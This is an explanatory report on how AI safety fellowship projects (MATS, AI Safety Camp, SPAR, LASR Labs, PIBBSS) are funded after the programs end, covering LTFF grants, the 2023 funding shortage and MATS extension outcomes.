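# Follow-on funding for AI safety fellowship projects

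## What happens to a project when a fellowship ends

AI safety fellowships are research programs, typically about three months long, for people entering the study of risks from advanced AI. A participant or small team works on a research question with an experienced researcher as mentor and presents the results at the end. Research camps are similar, but their participants are volunteers who meet online. Many projects are unfinished when the program ends, and follow-on funding pays for the person or team to continue. It may come from an outside grantmaker, from the program itself as a paid extension, or from donors who answer a public appeal.

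The number of people in this position is growing. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, counted 446 fellows to date in its call for the summer 2026 cohort and 631 alumni in its call for the winter 2027 cohort.

### How five of the programs work

MATS is a full-time program of 10 to 12 weeks. Each fellow works on an independent project, sometimes with other fellows under the same mentor, and meets the mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS research managers also see most fellows weekly. For the cohort that starts on January 19, 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month for living costs. It also covers housing, meals and travel, and provides a budget for computing time of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects and $8,000 for others.

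AI Safety Camp (AISC) runs online and part-time. People with a project idea and some research experience apply as project leads, pick their team from a pool of applicants, and meet the team every week. For the January to April 2026 edition, AISC asked leads for at least 10 hours a week. It had no money for stipends when it opened applications, and said that a late grant would cover them only for participants in low-income countries. Stipends are small even when the camp has funding. In the funding case for its 11th edition, AISC put them at $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member for the whole three months.

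SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is also remote and part-time, and offered more than 130 projects in its round of February 16 to May 16, 2026. Each mentor proposes a project and takes on as many mentees as they think worthwhile. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, and under SPAR's terms mentors work 2 to 10. SPAR lists experience, mentorship, contacts and some prize money at a final Demo Day as benefits for mentees, but not pay.

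Participants in LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) work full-time and in person in teams of three or four. The next round runs for 13 weeks from January 11, 2027. LASR Labs pays each participant £15,000 for living costs and also covers food, office space and flights. Each team has a supervisor and must write an academic paper and submit it before the program ends.

The PIBBSS fellowship recruits mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from other fields, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, and pairs each with a mentor. Its parent organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. The summer 2026 fellowship lasted three months in London, where PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus housing support. The current fellowship, with about 20 fellows, runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Fellows there receive $3,000 a month, accommodation,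 weekday meals and a return flight.

### Why the work runs over

Fellows have less time to work on a project than the length of a program suggests. A MATS fellow working 40 hours a week has 400 to 480 hours in total. A SPAR mentee has between 65 and 260, and an AISC lead who works the minimum has about 140. Some of that time goes to choosing a project. In the MATS stream that Anthropic researchers mentor, fellows spend about a week trying out projects and receive an assignment from the second week. LASR Labs sets aside its whole first week for choosing projects.

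No one knows at the start which projects will work. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 survey of projects on offer at four programs, Pranjal Garg calls the projects "more like a bet than a menu". A fellow who learns in week eight that a method works has two to four weeks left to test it on other models, compare it with simpler methods, check whether the effect holds under different settings, and write up the results. A negative result also takes time, because the fellow has to rule out a simple mistake.

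Conference deadlines can also delay publication. The large machine learning conferences each take papers once a year, and in recent years the deadlines have fallen around the end of January for ICML, in May for NeurIPS and around the end of September for ICLR. A SPAR team that finishes in the middle of May has probably just missed the NeurIPS deadline and has to wait about four months for the ICLR one. Reviews arrive some months after submission, often with requests for further experiments, and by then the team may be working on something else.

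A program can reduce this problem through its design, as LASR Labs does. It assigns three or four people full-time to one question and builds the schedule around submitting a paper. It reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. However, it also counts preprints and workshop papers as submitted papers. Preprints are posted online without review, and workshop papers are usually shorter and more lightly reviewed than main conference papers. A team that wants to turn either into a full conference paper still has work to do after week 13.

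MATS has never relied on fellows finishing their projects during the fellowship. It tells applicants that fellows in the Anthropic stream "frequently receive funding and continued mentorship" afterwards to complete their project. The usual result is a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

### What stops on the last day

The autumn 2026 cohort of MATS ended on December 4. Until then, under the program's advertised terms, a fellow had a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for compute, a desk, a room, meals, a research manager and a weekly hour with a mentor. A fellow without a place in the extension who wanted to submit to ICML at the end of January would have had to find about eight weeks of this support elsewhere. At the program's rates, that would be about $9,000 in stipend and up to $14,000 in compute, not including rent.

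The mentor's time is harder to price. Mentors mostly have jobs at AI companies, institutes and universities, and nothing obliges them to keep the weekly meeting once the program ends, though many do. SPAR reports that many pairs carry on past the three months, and its timeline ends with an "optional continuation". AI Safety Camp advises teams not to promise at the start to work beyond the official end, and encourages those who work well together to go on for as long as they like. This costs the program little and suits people with a salary or a university place, but it does not help someone who left a job to take part.

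Some fellows also lose the right to stay in the country. MATS provides J1 visas, the American category for exchange visitors, to international participants in Berkeley, but offers no visa support for its London office. LASR Labs helps with British visas under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme. Both kinds of visa require a sponsor and cover a particular exchange, so a foreign fellow who wants to finish the paper in the same city may need a new sponsor as well as new money, and a grant to an individual provides only the money.

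Participants in part-time programs have less to lose. An AISC volunteer without a stipend, for example, loses no income when the program ends in April. Funding becomes a problem if the project turns out to deserve full-time work, because the team has never had full-time pay and has to raise all of it.

### Three routes to continuation

**An outside grant** comes from a fund that has no part in the fellowship. The person or team applies, and the fund's staff or advisers decide. For years, people usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals. Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, gives early-stage grants to individuals and new projects, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and takes applications all year. Eight weeks of stipend and compute for one MATS fellow would fall near the bottom of that range.

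The applicant bears the risk of a gap in income. A fellow who waits for final results has a stronger case than one who applies halfway through with a plan and perhaps a first graph, but may go without pay for weeks until the fund decides. Ariel Gil, whose AISC project became the AI Standards Lab, wrote in support of the camp's funding case that projects "can be funded more easily" after some initial results, which favors waiting for fellows who can afford it. Programs can help fellows without giving them money. At MATS, for example, research managers help with grant applications and deadlines.

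At some programs, a fellow can apply for an extension. The program's staff, who have watched the work for two or three months, decide, usually with the mentor's opinion. MATS runs the largest such scheme, a funded extension phase of 6 to 12 months. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, offers strong projects up to six months of further funding, mentorship and workspace.

When a program funds its own extension, much of the risk moves from the fellow to the program, which has to raise the money before it knows how many projects will deserve it. Fellows can still be turned down, but those who get in face only a short gap. The MATS extension typically begins about two weeks after the main program and provides mentorship and compute along with the stipend. Extensions are open only to a program's own fellows, so a SPAR mentee with an equally good project cannot apply to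 the one at MATS. A program with no money to spare cannot offer an extension at all.

A researcher can raise money from the public by posting a proposal and budget on a site such as Manifund, a charitable funding platform where anyone may give. Each donor decides independently, and the platform checks the proposal before releasing money. Programs raise money this way too. For example, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a campaign by Remmelt Ellen, set a minimum of $20,000, and Manifund promised to return every pledge if the campaign raised less.

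That rule protects donors but leaves the whole risk with the researcher, who may spend weeks making a public case for the project and receive nothing. If a campaign passes the minimum but misses its goal, the researcher has to do a smaller project or the same one for less time. In exchange, the route is open to projects that one fund's advisers dislike, since such a project needs only a few donors who disagree with them.

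### Money that is not follow-on funding

Three other kinds of support often appear in the same appeals and the same lists of results.

Donations to a program pay for its next cohort. AI Safety Camp, for example, said in its campaign that the first $126,000 would cover the basic costs of its 12th edition, including the organizers' salaries. None of that money continues a project from the 11th. Follow-on funding can also differ greatly in size from donations to the program. In an earlier funding case, AI Safety Camp asked for $40,000 to run an edition of 25 projects, and reported that projects begun at its past editions had gone on to receive $1.4 million in grants. That total includes grants to anything that started at the camp, however long afterwards and however much the project had changed, and $305,000 of it went to a project that one of the organizers leads. A small gift to the camp may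 lead to much larger grants for its teams, but other funders had to agree to each of the past grants, and a gift does not commit them to the next one.

Research expenses during the program are a separate category. SPAR lets projects apply for up to $30,000 for compute, access to commercial models and similar costs. This money can determine whether a project finishes on time, and so whether it needs follow-on funding, but it is only for the three months of the program and doesn't cover living costs. In the AISC campaign, the same donations pay the organizers and provide up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute.

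A job or PhD place after a fellowship supports the person but may end the project. One SPAR mentee, who worked on detecting undesired behavior in AI models, was offered an AI safety role at Google during the program and started as it ended. This is a success for a program meant to bring people into the field, but the career figures that programs publish do not show what happened to the research. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, a figure that includes both people who stayed with their supervisors and people who left their topic.

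The new MATS Residency is a job, though it resembles a longer extension because it lasts 6 to 24 months and is explicitly open to some MATS alumni. MATS pays residents a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 with health insurance and a pension, and wants experienced researchers with a substantial body of work. The residency's track for founders of new research agendas turns away applicants who want to extend an existing one. A fellow with a half-finished paper would therefore have to look elsewhere for funding to finish it.

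## Grants from outside funders, 2018 to early 2024

AI Safety Camp ran its first edition in 2018, and teams that wanted to continue afterwards had to look for outside grants. AI Safety Camp lists, by project, the grants it knows of. The list repeatedly includes grants from the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gave most of the larger sums. The other funders include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

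| Edition | Project | LTFF | SFF | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded Rationality | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | Modelling Cooperation | – | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| 4 | Survey | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| 5 | Pessimistic Agents | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| 5 | Multi-Objective Alignment | 26 | – | 20 | 46 |
| 6 | Language Models as Tools for Alignment | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| 6 | Modularity | 125 | – | – | 125 |
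| 7 | AGI Inherent Non-Safety | – | 305 | – | 305 |
| 8 | Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI | – | 184 | 410 | 594 |
| 9 | Data Disclosure | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| 9 | VAISU | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| | All projects | 179 | 715 | 484 | 1,378 |

The entries total $1.378 million, which AISC rounds to $1.4 million. Three projects received $1.139 million (83%), and the policy project alone received 43% of the total. The median project received $30,000, enough to pay one person for about five months at the LTFF's 2023 rates. The LTFF funded six of the eleven projects but supplied only 13% of the money, and most of its share went to one team.

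An earlier version of the list omitted that team's grant. Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked on the modularity project and later joined Apollo Research, noticed the omission while reading one of the camp's funding appeals. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer who had missed the $125,000 when searching for grants, added it. Without it, the LTFF's total would have been $54,000.

The corrected list still omits three LTFF grants. The fund gave Bushnaq and a colleague another $72,560 for work on modularity in January 2023. In the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues record a further $64,002 for Bushnaq and Avery Griffin to work on the same subject. The fund also paid Jacques Thibodeau $22,000 in June 2022 to continue a camp project on tools for alignment research. The three grants total about $159,000, nearly as much as the total AISC credits to the LTFF.

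It is harder to tell how often camp teams succeed in raising money. Nine of the listed projects came from the 74 teams in the first eight editions, or 12%. But AISC does not report how many teams applied for a grant, and many volunteers with jobs or degrees to return to may never have wanted one. There is also no comparison with similar people who did not attend. Bushnaq believes the camp made a large difference to him and that no other program he knew of could have replaced it. However, he belongs to one of the best-funded teams, and people whose applications failed have less reason to comment on a fundraising page.

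### MATS scholars and the LTFF

Camp teams applied to the LTFF a few at a time, but MATS (then called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative) produced whole cohorts of scholars, as it called its fellows, who needed money in the same month. The LTFF had helped create this demand by funding the program. *April 2023*, the fund's payout report for the 16 months to that date (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $316,000 for MATS among the highlights. Caleb Parikh, who wrote up that grant, thought one drawback was that the program gave scholars fewer natural routes into a managed job than an internship would. Scholars finished with a mentor and a half-done project but no employer, and many applied to the LTFF for money.

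Scholars mentored by John Wentworth had to seek LTFF grants to continue into the four-month extension that followed the main program. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $245,000 to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, for a London extension of the third cohort. The same month, the LTFF gave Quentin Feuillade-Montixi $32,000 for four months of extension work there.

One early grant went to four scholars who wanted six more months to work on a method for detecting when a model's output differs from what it internally represents as true. They asked for $167,480, or about $7,000 per person per month. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, expected the project to improve monitoring of AI systems slightly at most, even if it worked. Larsen thought the team's ideas were reasonable but not amazing, and noted that none of the four had an established research record. Strong references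 from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, who had developed the original method, made Larsen much more enthusiastic, and the fund approved the grant.

The fund managers also judged other applicants against MATS graduates. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for help with a master's degree at Stanford, they compared him with "marginal MATS graduates", according to Zhang and colleagues. They considered him more self-directed than the median graduate, but thought he would have less alignment mentorship than someone in the extension.

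### What a month of research cost

Zhang and colleagues describe 15 grants as continuing or following MATS work, worth about $457,000 in all. Twelve of them name the recipient and give a length:

| Recipient | Awarded | Months | Grant | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Ng | May 2023 | 6 | $32,650 | $5,442 |
| Shashwat Goel | Sept 2023 | 3 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | Oct 2023 | 3 | $27,892 | $9,297 |
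| Chris Mathwin | Jan 2024 | 6 | $28,325 | $4,721 |
| Keith Wynroe | Feb 2024 | 5 | $22,395 | $4,479 |
| Aidan Ewart | March 2024 | 4 | $23,159 | $5,790 |
| Arjun Panickssery | March 2024 | 4 | $34,100 | $8,525 |
| Yoav Tzfati | March 2024 | 4 | $62,150 | $15,538 |
| Garrett Baker | March 2024 | 3 | $17,500 | $5,833 |
| Teunis van der Weij | April 2024 | 4 | $30,458 | $7,615 |
| Abhay Sheshadri | April 2024 | 4 | $15,075 | $3,769 |
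| Danielle Ensign | April 2024 | 6 | $60,000 | $10,000 |

The median of the twelve awards is about $5,800 a month. Seven of them date from March and April 2024, as one would expect when a cohort finishes together. At the median rate, funding 30 scholars to continue for four months would cost about $700,000. By comparison, in 2023 the LTFF wanted to spend $1 million a month across all its grants.

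Part of the fourfold spread comes from how the fund set pay. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he started with what the person could earn in industry and subtracted 30%. He also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Since the fund looked at industry pay where the grantee would work, two people doing similar research in different cities could receive very different amounts. Some grants may also include compute, so the monthly figures may cover more than living costs.

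### Sparse autoencoders, and a dispute about credit

The best-known research from these grants is about how language models work internally. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes a model hard to interpret. To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's internal activity using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name.

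Hoagy Cunningham worked on sparse autoencoders as a MATS scholar and was first author of a paper on them. Logan Smith was also on the team. The Long-Term Future Fund had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, including a grant in October 2023 for further work on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham received $35,923 that month to draft a paper by the end of the MATS phase and continue the research. Anthropic published similar work around the same time, and it caused much more excitement.

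Linchuan Zhang, the second payout report's main author, wrote in it that the independent researchers and Anthropic had together produced some of 2023's most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability. A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it contained enough evidence for other researchers to build on, while the independent work did not settle the matter. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted to lacking the expertise to judge. In reply to a reader's question, Zhang said the critic did not work at Anthropic.

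If the critic is right, the field would have had much the same result without the LTFF's money, and the grants were mostly worth making for the people they trained. That view also has some support, since Zhang believed Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. Either way, Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they chose to highlight are probably unrepresentative of the average grant.

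### The shortage of 2023

Grants from the LTFF, which announced its closure in 2026, became much harder to get in 2023. The rates below exclude applications that the fund rejected without a full review.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Funding recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Per month | about $810,000 | about $570,000 |
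| Acceptance rate | 50.0% | 23.7% |

MATS does not explain all of this. The 15 continuation grants made up about 7% of the money recommended in the second period, although other grants may have gone to MATS scholars without the program being named. The number of applications does not explain it either. The fund decided on 825 applications in the second period, or 75 a month, compared with the 69 a month it received in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023.

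The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to AI safety work, collapsed in November 2022, and the LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of that year. Bergal and colleagues estimate that 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new bar. The fund raised the bar several more times in 2023 as its cash ran low, and the bar peaked around September. The fund also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because it thought other funders and employers now covered the field better. Many MATS scholars worked in this field.

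On July 3, 2023, the LTFF had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants it had judged good enough to make. At the end of August, Zhang (posting as Linch) and Parikh (2023) published an appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, for the LTFF and its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure. They sought $6.2 million for the LTFF over six months. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million, so the public would have to give $2.7 million.

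Habryka attributed some of the shortage to the large number of MATS participants applying to continue their research. He called their applications "highly time-sensitive and of higher-than-usual quality". If so, they probably raised the fund's acceptance rate and made it harder for other applicants to get funding. Two weeks later the LTFF had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, which was enough to spend about $550,000 a month.

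### Whether Open Philanthropy should have paid

Habryka described the next $1.3 million of grants as among the best he had seen as a grantmaker. One reader of the appeal asked why, if the projects were that good, Open Philanthropy did not fund them itself, since it had far more money.

Two explanations were given: the funders disagreed about what was good, and staff were limited. A fund manager estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees, while Open Philanthropy's team for building the longtermist community made 350 to 450 with seven or eight. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grants were perhaps 10 to 20 times larger, so the comparison makes the LTFF look more efficient than it was. Still, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally, confirmed that staffing was a bottleneck. Only one person there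 worked full-time on grants for technical AI safety, and the organization had no open application for that kind of research. Only about 10% of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. The grantmaker still thought Open Philanthropy might fund some MATS scholars.

Passing applications from the LTFF to Open Philanthropy was not simple, even though the LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, worked there. Open Philanthropy did not want to be obliged to assess every application the LTFF liked but could not afford to fund. The LTFF also wanted more distance from Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Linch and Parikh argued that people with small projects should be able to disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their future funding.

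In a statement that EA Funds published about the matching offer, Open Philanthropy said the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement and that the money would otherwise probably go to its other longtermist grants. A donor who gave $1 therefore moved $2 to the LTFF but probably did not increase the field's total funding by that much.

The staffing argument is a good reason for Open Philanthropy not to assess scholars one by one, but a weaker reason not to fund them in bulk, which the Conjecture grant had done a few months earlier. If a program can be trusted to choose scholars, deciding whether to fund it takes a grantmaker much less time than making 30 decisions about individuals.

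### Instalments or payment up front

Another argument began when a donor asked how much more a gift was worth now than later. Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful to the funds as $140 in three months, though he stressed that this was mostly a gut impression. Tyler Maule, another commenter, doubted this. He suggested that if money was really that scarce, the LTFF could pay half of each grant now and the rest in three months, when larger donors would probably have given. It could then support 14 researchers in instalments for what it would cost to pay 10 up front.

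The fund's side had several objections:

- Independent research on a 12-month grant was already precarious, and some people would leave for universities or companies if the horizon shrank to three months.
- Those who stayed would spend much of the time looking for jobs.
- A project lead could not easily hire anyone on a three-month promise, and it might be impossible to fund a graduate student for part of a semester.

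Maule accepted that instalments were worse for the researcher but still preferred funding 14 researchers on bad terms to funding 10 on good ones. The disagreement narrowed when the LTFF's side explained that it was comparing money it already had with money donors might be considering but had not promised. Maule could "totally understand" preferring real dollars to hypothetical ones. Maule had also proposed that the fund borrow about $300,000 against its expected year-end donations, and Linch was open to borrowing if donors made firm commitments.

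For follow-on funding in particular, I-can't-plan objections carry less weight than they do for a year of independent research.

Eight of the twelve MATS grants with a stated length ran for four months or less, so a three-month instalment would have covered most of the work. The risk is mainly to someone who needs the second payment to finish a paper, because a project that stops after three months may leave nothing to publish.

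### Grants on hold

By holding grants, the fund avoided promising money it did not have, but applicants had to wait longer. One person who had applied at the end of April 2023 wrote that they had heard nothing in four months, despite emailing twice. The fund apologized for missing the emails. Another commenter had spoken to an applicant who did not know that the fund was holding grants.

In a public question session that September, Linch said the median wait was usually about a month and the average two months, and called this "obviously very bad". Holding applications and trying to refer them to other grantmakers both took time, and a higher bar made borderline decisions harder because the fund was now choosing between better projects. At $5,800 a month, a scholar who waited two months without other income would have needed $11,600.

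A critic in the same session pointed out that the fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. The critic argued that donors should look for another alternative to Open Philanthropy if the LTFF could not manage the basics. Linch thought this "very fair", but Parikh did not, and said he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, SFF and the philanthropic adviser Longview. A commenter with nonprofit fundraising experience guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders.

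One defender of the fund blamed its slow decisions on a fivefold rise in applications over one or two years. The published figures show a smaller increase, from 35 applications a month in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, or about 2.6 times, though that is still a lot for a fund staffed mostly by part-timers. The comparison with other foundations is little comfort to scholars whose stipends have stopped, because they often have to take a job, while a charity with salaried staff can wait three months for a decision.

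A few people received grants for research they had already done, including Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, who each got $14,880 from the LTFF in October 2023. Donors eventually used up Open Philanthropy's entire matching offer, and by spring 2024 the LTFF had lowered its funding bar back to roughly its early 2023 level, according to Zhang and colleagues.

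## MATS brings the extension into its own budget, 2024 to 2026

On April 1, 2024, as the shortage at the LTFF eased, 36 MATS scholars began a four-month extension phase. MATS calls it 5.1 because it followed main program 5.0. To get in, a scholar needed an endorsement from their mentor, a research plan that MATS alumni and contractors rated highly, and their own funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS supplied research managers, mentoring and access to offices.

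Outside funders therefore had something close to a veto over who took part, because a scholar who had convinced the mentor and the reviewers could still lose the place if a grant application failed. By 2026 MATS paid for the extension from its own budget, and about three-quarters of its fellows continued into it.

### How the funding condition disappeared

In its September 2024 call for the winter program (7.0), MATS (2024) still offered a four-month extension and said that acceptance depended largely on mentor endorsements and "securing external funding". Six months later, in the call for the summer 2025 program (8.0), MATS (2025) dropped external funding and listed mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of scholars' mid-program research plans as the criteria. The extension now lasted 6 to 12 months.

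By January 2026, MATS (2026) was advertising the extension as "fully-funded", again with endorsement and double-blind review as the conditions.

| | Length | Conditions for entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, spring 2024 | 4 months | Endorsement, plan review, outside funding |
| 7.0 call, September 2024 | 4 months | Endorsement, outside funding |
| 8.0 call, March 2025 | 6–12 months | Endorsement, double-blind plan review |
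| Summer 2026 call | 6–12 months, fully funded | Endorsement, double-blind review of program milestones |

MATS advertised an extension stipend of $7,680 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month for fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort. The stipend alone is about a third more than the median LTFF grant to a MATS scholar, which was $5,800 a month. Over six months, the new rates come to $46,080 in stipend and $48,000 in compute.

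### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy was already paying for much of the main program. In June 2024, it recommended two grants totaling $3,382,029 for the 6.0 and 7.0 cohorts (Open Philanthropy, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024).

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $709,567 for an extension. The grant went to AI Safety Support, which paid MATS stipends at the time, and was meant to let up to 10 mentors and scholars continue their research, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024). (Good Ventures is the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.) An equal split among ten people would be about $71,000 each, or a year at the LTFF's median rate. Open Philanthropy had funded an extension in bulk once before, through Conjecture in 2023, but this grant came only a month after MATS told applicants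 to find external funding.

Open Philanthropy also paid for research costs. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) lists a $660,000 grant, awarded in December 2024, for projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort. Open Philanthropy lists two grants totaling $2,321,550 for research projects in the same cohort, and the $660,000 grant is probably one of them.

The largest award came in May 2025, when Open Philanthropy gave MATS $23.6 million in general support over two years. That is just under $1 million a month, about the monthly total the LTFF had wanted to spend on all its grants in 2023. MATS can spend general support on anything it does, so one cannot tell from the size of the award how much of it pays for extensions. One cannot tell from the timing either, because MATS published the new entry rules in March, two months before the award, so it either expected the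 money or had another way to pay.

The old arrangement would have been hard to keep at the new size. Six months of stipends for 75 fellows would cost about $3.5 million at 2026 rates, excluding compute. By comparison, the LTFF recommended $6.29 million for all its grants in the 11 months to March 2024.

### Results of the spring 2024 extension

The retrospective on MATS 5.1, by Henning Bartsch of MATS and colleagues, is the most detailed published evidence on any MATS extension. Fifty scholars applied and 36 got in, up from 26 in the previous extension. About 16 worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office; four at FAR Labs in Berkeley; and the rest remotely. Sixteen scholars, most based at LISA, answered a survey near the end of the extension, and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months after it ended.

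Nobody dropped out. Around 75% published their research in some form, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear. MATS reports in the summary that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all scholars, but in the body that around 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

The summary's version fits the numbers slightly better. No whole number of people out of 16, 18 or 36 rounds to 57%, but 8 out of 14 does. Fourteen of the 18 follow-up respondents would be 78%, close to the 75% who published. This is weak evidence because MATS gives both percentages as approximate, so it is safer to say only that between two-fifths and three-fifths of scholars had a peer-reviewed paper.

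On jobs, 61% of the follow-up group (11 people) were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% (four people) were doing some safety-related work. The remaining 17% (three people) were unemployed. By type of work, the percentages translate into roughly these numbers:

| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
| Established organization | 3 |
| Co-founded a safety organization (Decode Research) | 1 |
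| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |
| Unemployed | 3 |

The figure for established organizations comes from the body of the retrospective. In the summary, MATS reports that only 6%, or one person, joined a technical safety organization. Both figures can be right if the other two people joined established organizations that don't focus on technical safety.

Independent research was the most common outcome, and independent researchers usually need another grant. The extension had therefore delayed the search for funding by four months for perhaps a third of the respondents. Most scholars considering independent research had told MATS that they worried about how stable it would be.

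Few scholars got the job they had planned on. Around 43% named an existing safety organization as their first choice in the earlier survey, but MATS could identify only one clear success among them. Two people who wanted to start or continue a PhD did so. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models) and did so, though several tried. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was out of work.

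MATS called the unemployment a "partial failure of our offboarding processes". It had no deliberate process for career planning during the extension, and it found that some scholars had no backup when their first plan failed. It proposed regular career coaching and identifying scholars at risk earlier, for example because of visa limits or gaps in technical skill. These changes are sensible, but coaching does not create jobs, and MATS acknowledged that the field had more researchers than jobs.

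### What scholars valued, and what they missed

Almost all the scholars had applied for the extension because their projects were only starting to gain momentum after ten weeks. They described the main program as the time for learning the field and choosing a question, and the extension as the time for finishing experiments and writing papers. One scholar, Sara Price, said "the extension is actually the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore and to work with people in other streams.

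They were more divided about their own output, with equal shares feeling that they had fallen short of, met, or exceeded their initial goals.

Mentors gave less time in the extension than in the main program, and research managers partly made up for it. Scholars therefore found the managers more useful than before, especially for weekly accountability and preparing conference papers. But junior scholars who had never had a manager were sometimes unsure what to ask for.

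Some scholars felt isolated. Nearly half the cohort worked remotely, and 17% of those who signed up for a desk in London used it little or not at all. One group of new scholars was unknowingly extending an earlier scholar's research, and an introduction to that scholar would have saved them several weeks of work. Past participants advised future ones to look for collaborators early, plan for an absent mentor and avoid isolating themselves "in pursuit of productivity".

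Scholars asked for soft deadlines tied to conferences and for regular discussions with the rest of the cohort. MATS said it would try light structure like this. The requests suggest that a grant that only paid for their time would have served some of them poorly.

### The 14 who did not get in

The retrospective includes no outcomes for the 14 applicants MATS turned down, so nobody can say how much the extension contributed. A scholar with an enthusiastic mentor, a strong plan and a grant was likely to publish something even without the extension. If ten of the 14 had also published, the extension would look much less important than if two had.

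Everyone in 5.1 had outside funding, so the results combine the effect of the grant with the effect of MATS's managers, offices and colleagues. Data on the rejected group could also have helped separate these effects. Outcomes for scholars who had a grant but no place would show what money does without the program, and outcomes for those with a strong plan but no grant would show what happens without either. MATS did not publish how many of the 14 fell into each group.

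The follow-up is also missing half the cohort. Depending on what the other 18 scholars were doing, between three and 21 of the 36 could have been unemployed, and between 11 and 29 could have been working full-time on AI safety. The extremes are unlikely, and MATS said the findings matched what its staff had heard informally. Still, people who are doing well may be more likely to respond.

### Later cohorts

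MATS reported in autumn 2025 that 75 of the 98 fellows in its summer program went on to a six-month extension. In January 2026 it again put the share at about 75%, and estimated that the extension made up about 60% of the time fellows spend at MATS. That estimate is about right for a 12-week program from which three-quarters of fellows continue for six months.

More recently, MATS said in its autumn 2026 call that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. In its winter 2027 call, written in August, it said instead that more than 80% of those who apply receive one. The August wording matches the MATS website, which lists an acceptance rate of roughly 80% among applicants. It also fits the earlier continuation rate, since 80% of applicants being accepted and 75% of fellows continuing would mean that about 94% of fellows apply.

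No retrospective as detailed as the one on 5.1 covers these larger cohorts, but an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 allows a rough comparison. An unsigned analysis of the survey by MATS groups 106 respondents by the last phase they attended, which separates people who stopped after a main program (5.0, 6.0, 7.0) from those who went on to its extension (5.1, 6.1, 7.1). Converted from percentages, the counts are:

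| Last phase | Respondents | Any publication | Top-tier conference paper | Funding after MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 6.1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 7.1 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 |

In total, 29 of the 36 extension alumni (81%) had published something, compared with 20 of the 27 others (74%). The shares with papers at top conferences were almost the same, at 42% and 41%. The table leaves out the summer 2025 cohort, whose extension had barely begun.

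This is surprising if the extension is where projects become papers. But the groups are tiny, and alumni chose whether to answer, which MATS says skews the results toward the successful ones. Some people who stopped after the main program left for a good job or a PhD, so that group is a poor stand-in for rejected applicants. The survey is the best available comparison, and it offers little support for a large effect, though it cannot show that the extension has no effect.

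The employment columns in the same analysis are unusable. They list 100% of the 8.1 respondents at frontier labs and 94% at AI safety organizations, but the accompanying text gives 50 to 80% or more at safety organizations.

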